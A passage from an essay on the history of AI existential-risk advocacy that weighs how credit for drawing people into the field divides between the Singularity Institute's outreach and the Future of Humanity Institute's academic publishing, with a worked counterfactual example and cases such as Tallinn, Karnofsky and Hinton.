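Many people close to the two organisations have said that each needed the other. In a comment on *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, a Singularity Institute employee called them "quite nicely complementary". The employee said that FHI could add credibility and produce peer-reviewed papers, while the Singularity Institute could do "weird things" that brought in large numbers of new people, and had worked behind the scenes to get effective altruists to take existential risk seriously. Another reader suggested that FHI's position gave it resources but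 forced it to be conservative, while the Singularity Institute had less money and more freedom.

This was a convenient view for an employee to take, since it meant that neither organisation had to change. But it would explain why the credit is so hard to divide. Suppose, for example, that publication alone would have brought 10 good researchers into the field, outreach alone 20, and both together 60. Without publication the field would have lost 40 people, and without outreach it would have lost 50. Those losses add up to 90, although only 60 people joined. Either strategy can accurately be credited with most of the result, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

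Alternatively, the two strategies might have reached mostly the same people. If each alone would have brought 50 of the 60, removing either one would have lost only 10. Bostrom's papers and the Sequences were substitutes for readers who would have found either one without the other.

Outreach may also have sometimes made publication harder. FHI's researchers were trying to persuade academics that extinction was a serious subject while Yudkowsky, one of their best-known allies, was writing Harry Potter fan fiction. At least one LessWrong reader dismissed the danger for years because of how he wrote about it. Nobody has measured how many academics stayed away for similar reasons, so the drawbacks of combining outreach with publication are harder to see than the benefits.

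Still, the known cases mostly favour some form of dependence between the two strategies. Chalmers's paper followed an invitation to a popular conference. Tallinn came through outreach and then funded academic institutes. Karnofsky had heard the Institute's arguments for years, but he acted on them only under the influence of a book from Oxford and friends in effective altruism. Outreach seems to have been more important for finding the first supporters, and publication for persuading cautious people with large budgets and reputations to protect.

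Progress in AI also persuaded many people. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he had once thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but the latest systems had changed his mind. He and others like him might have become worried even if neither institute had existed, but they would have lacked the earlier work and the few hundred people who had already spent years thinking about the problem.
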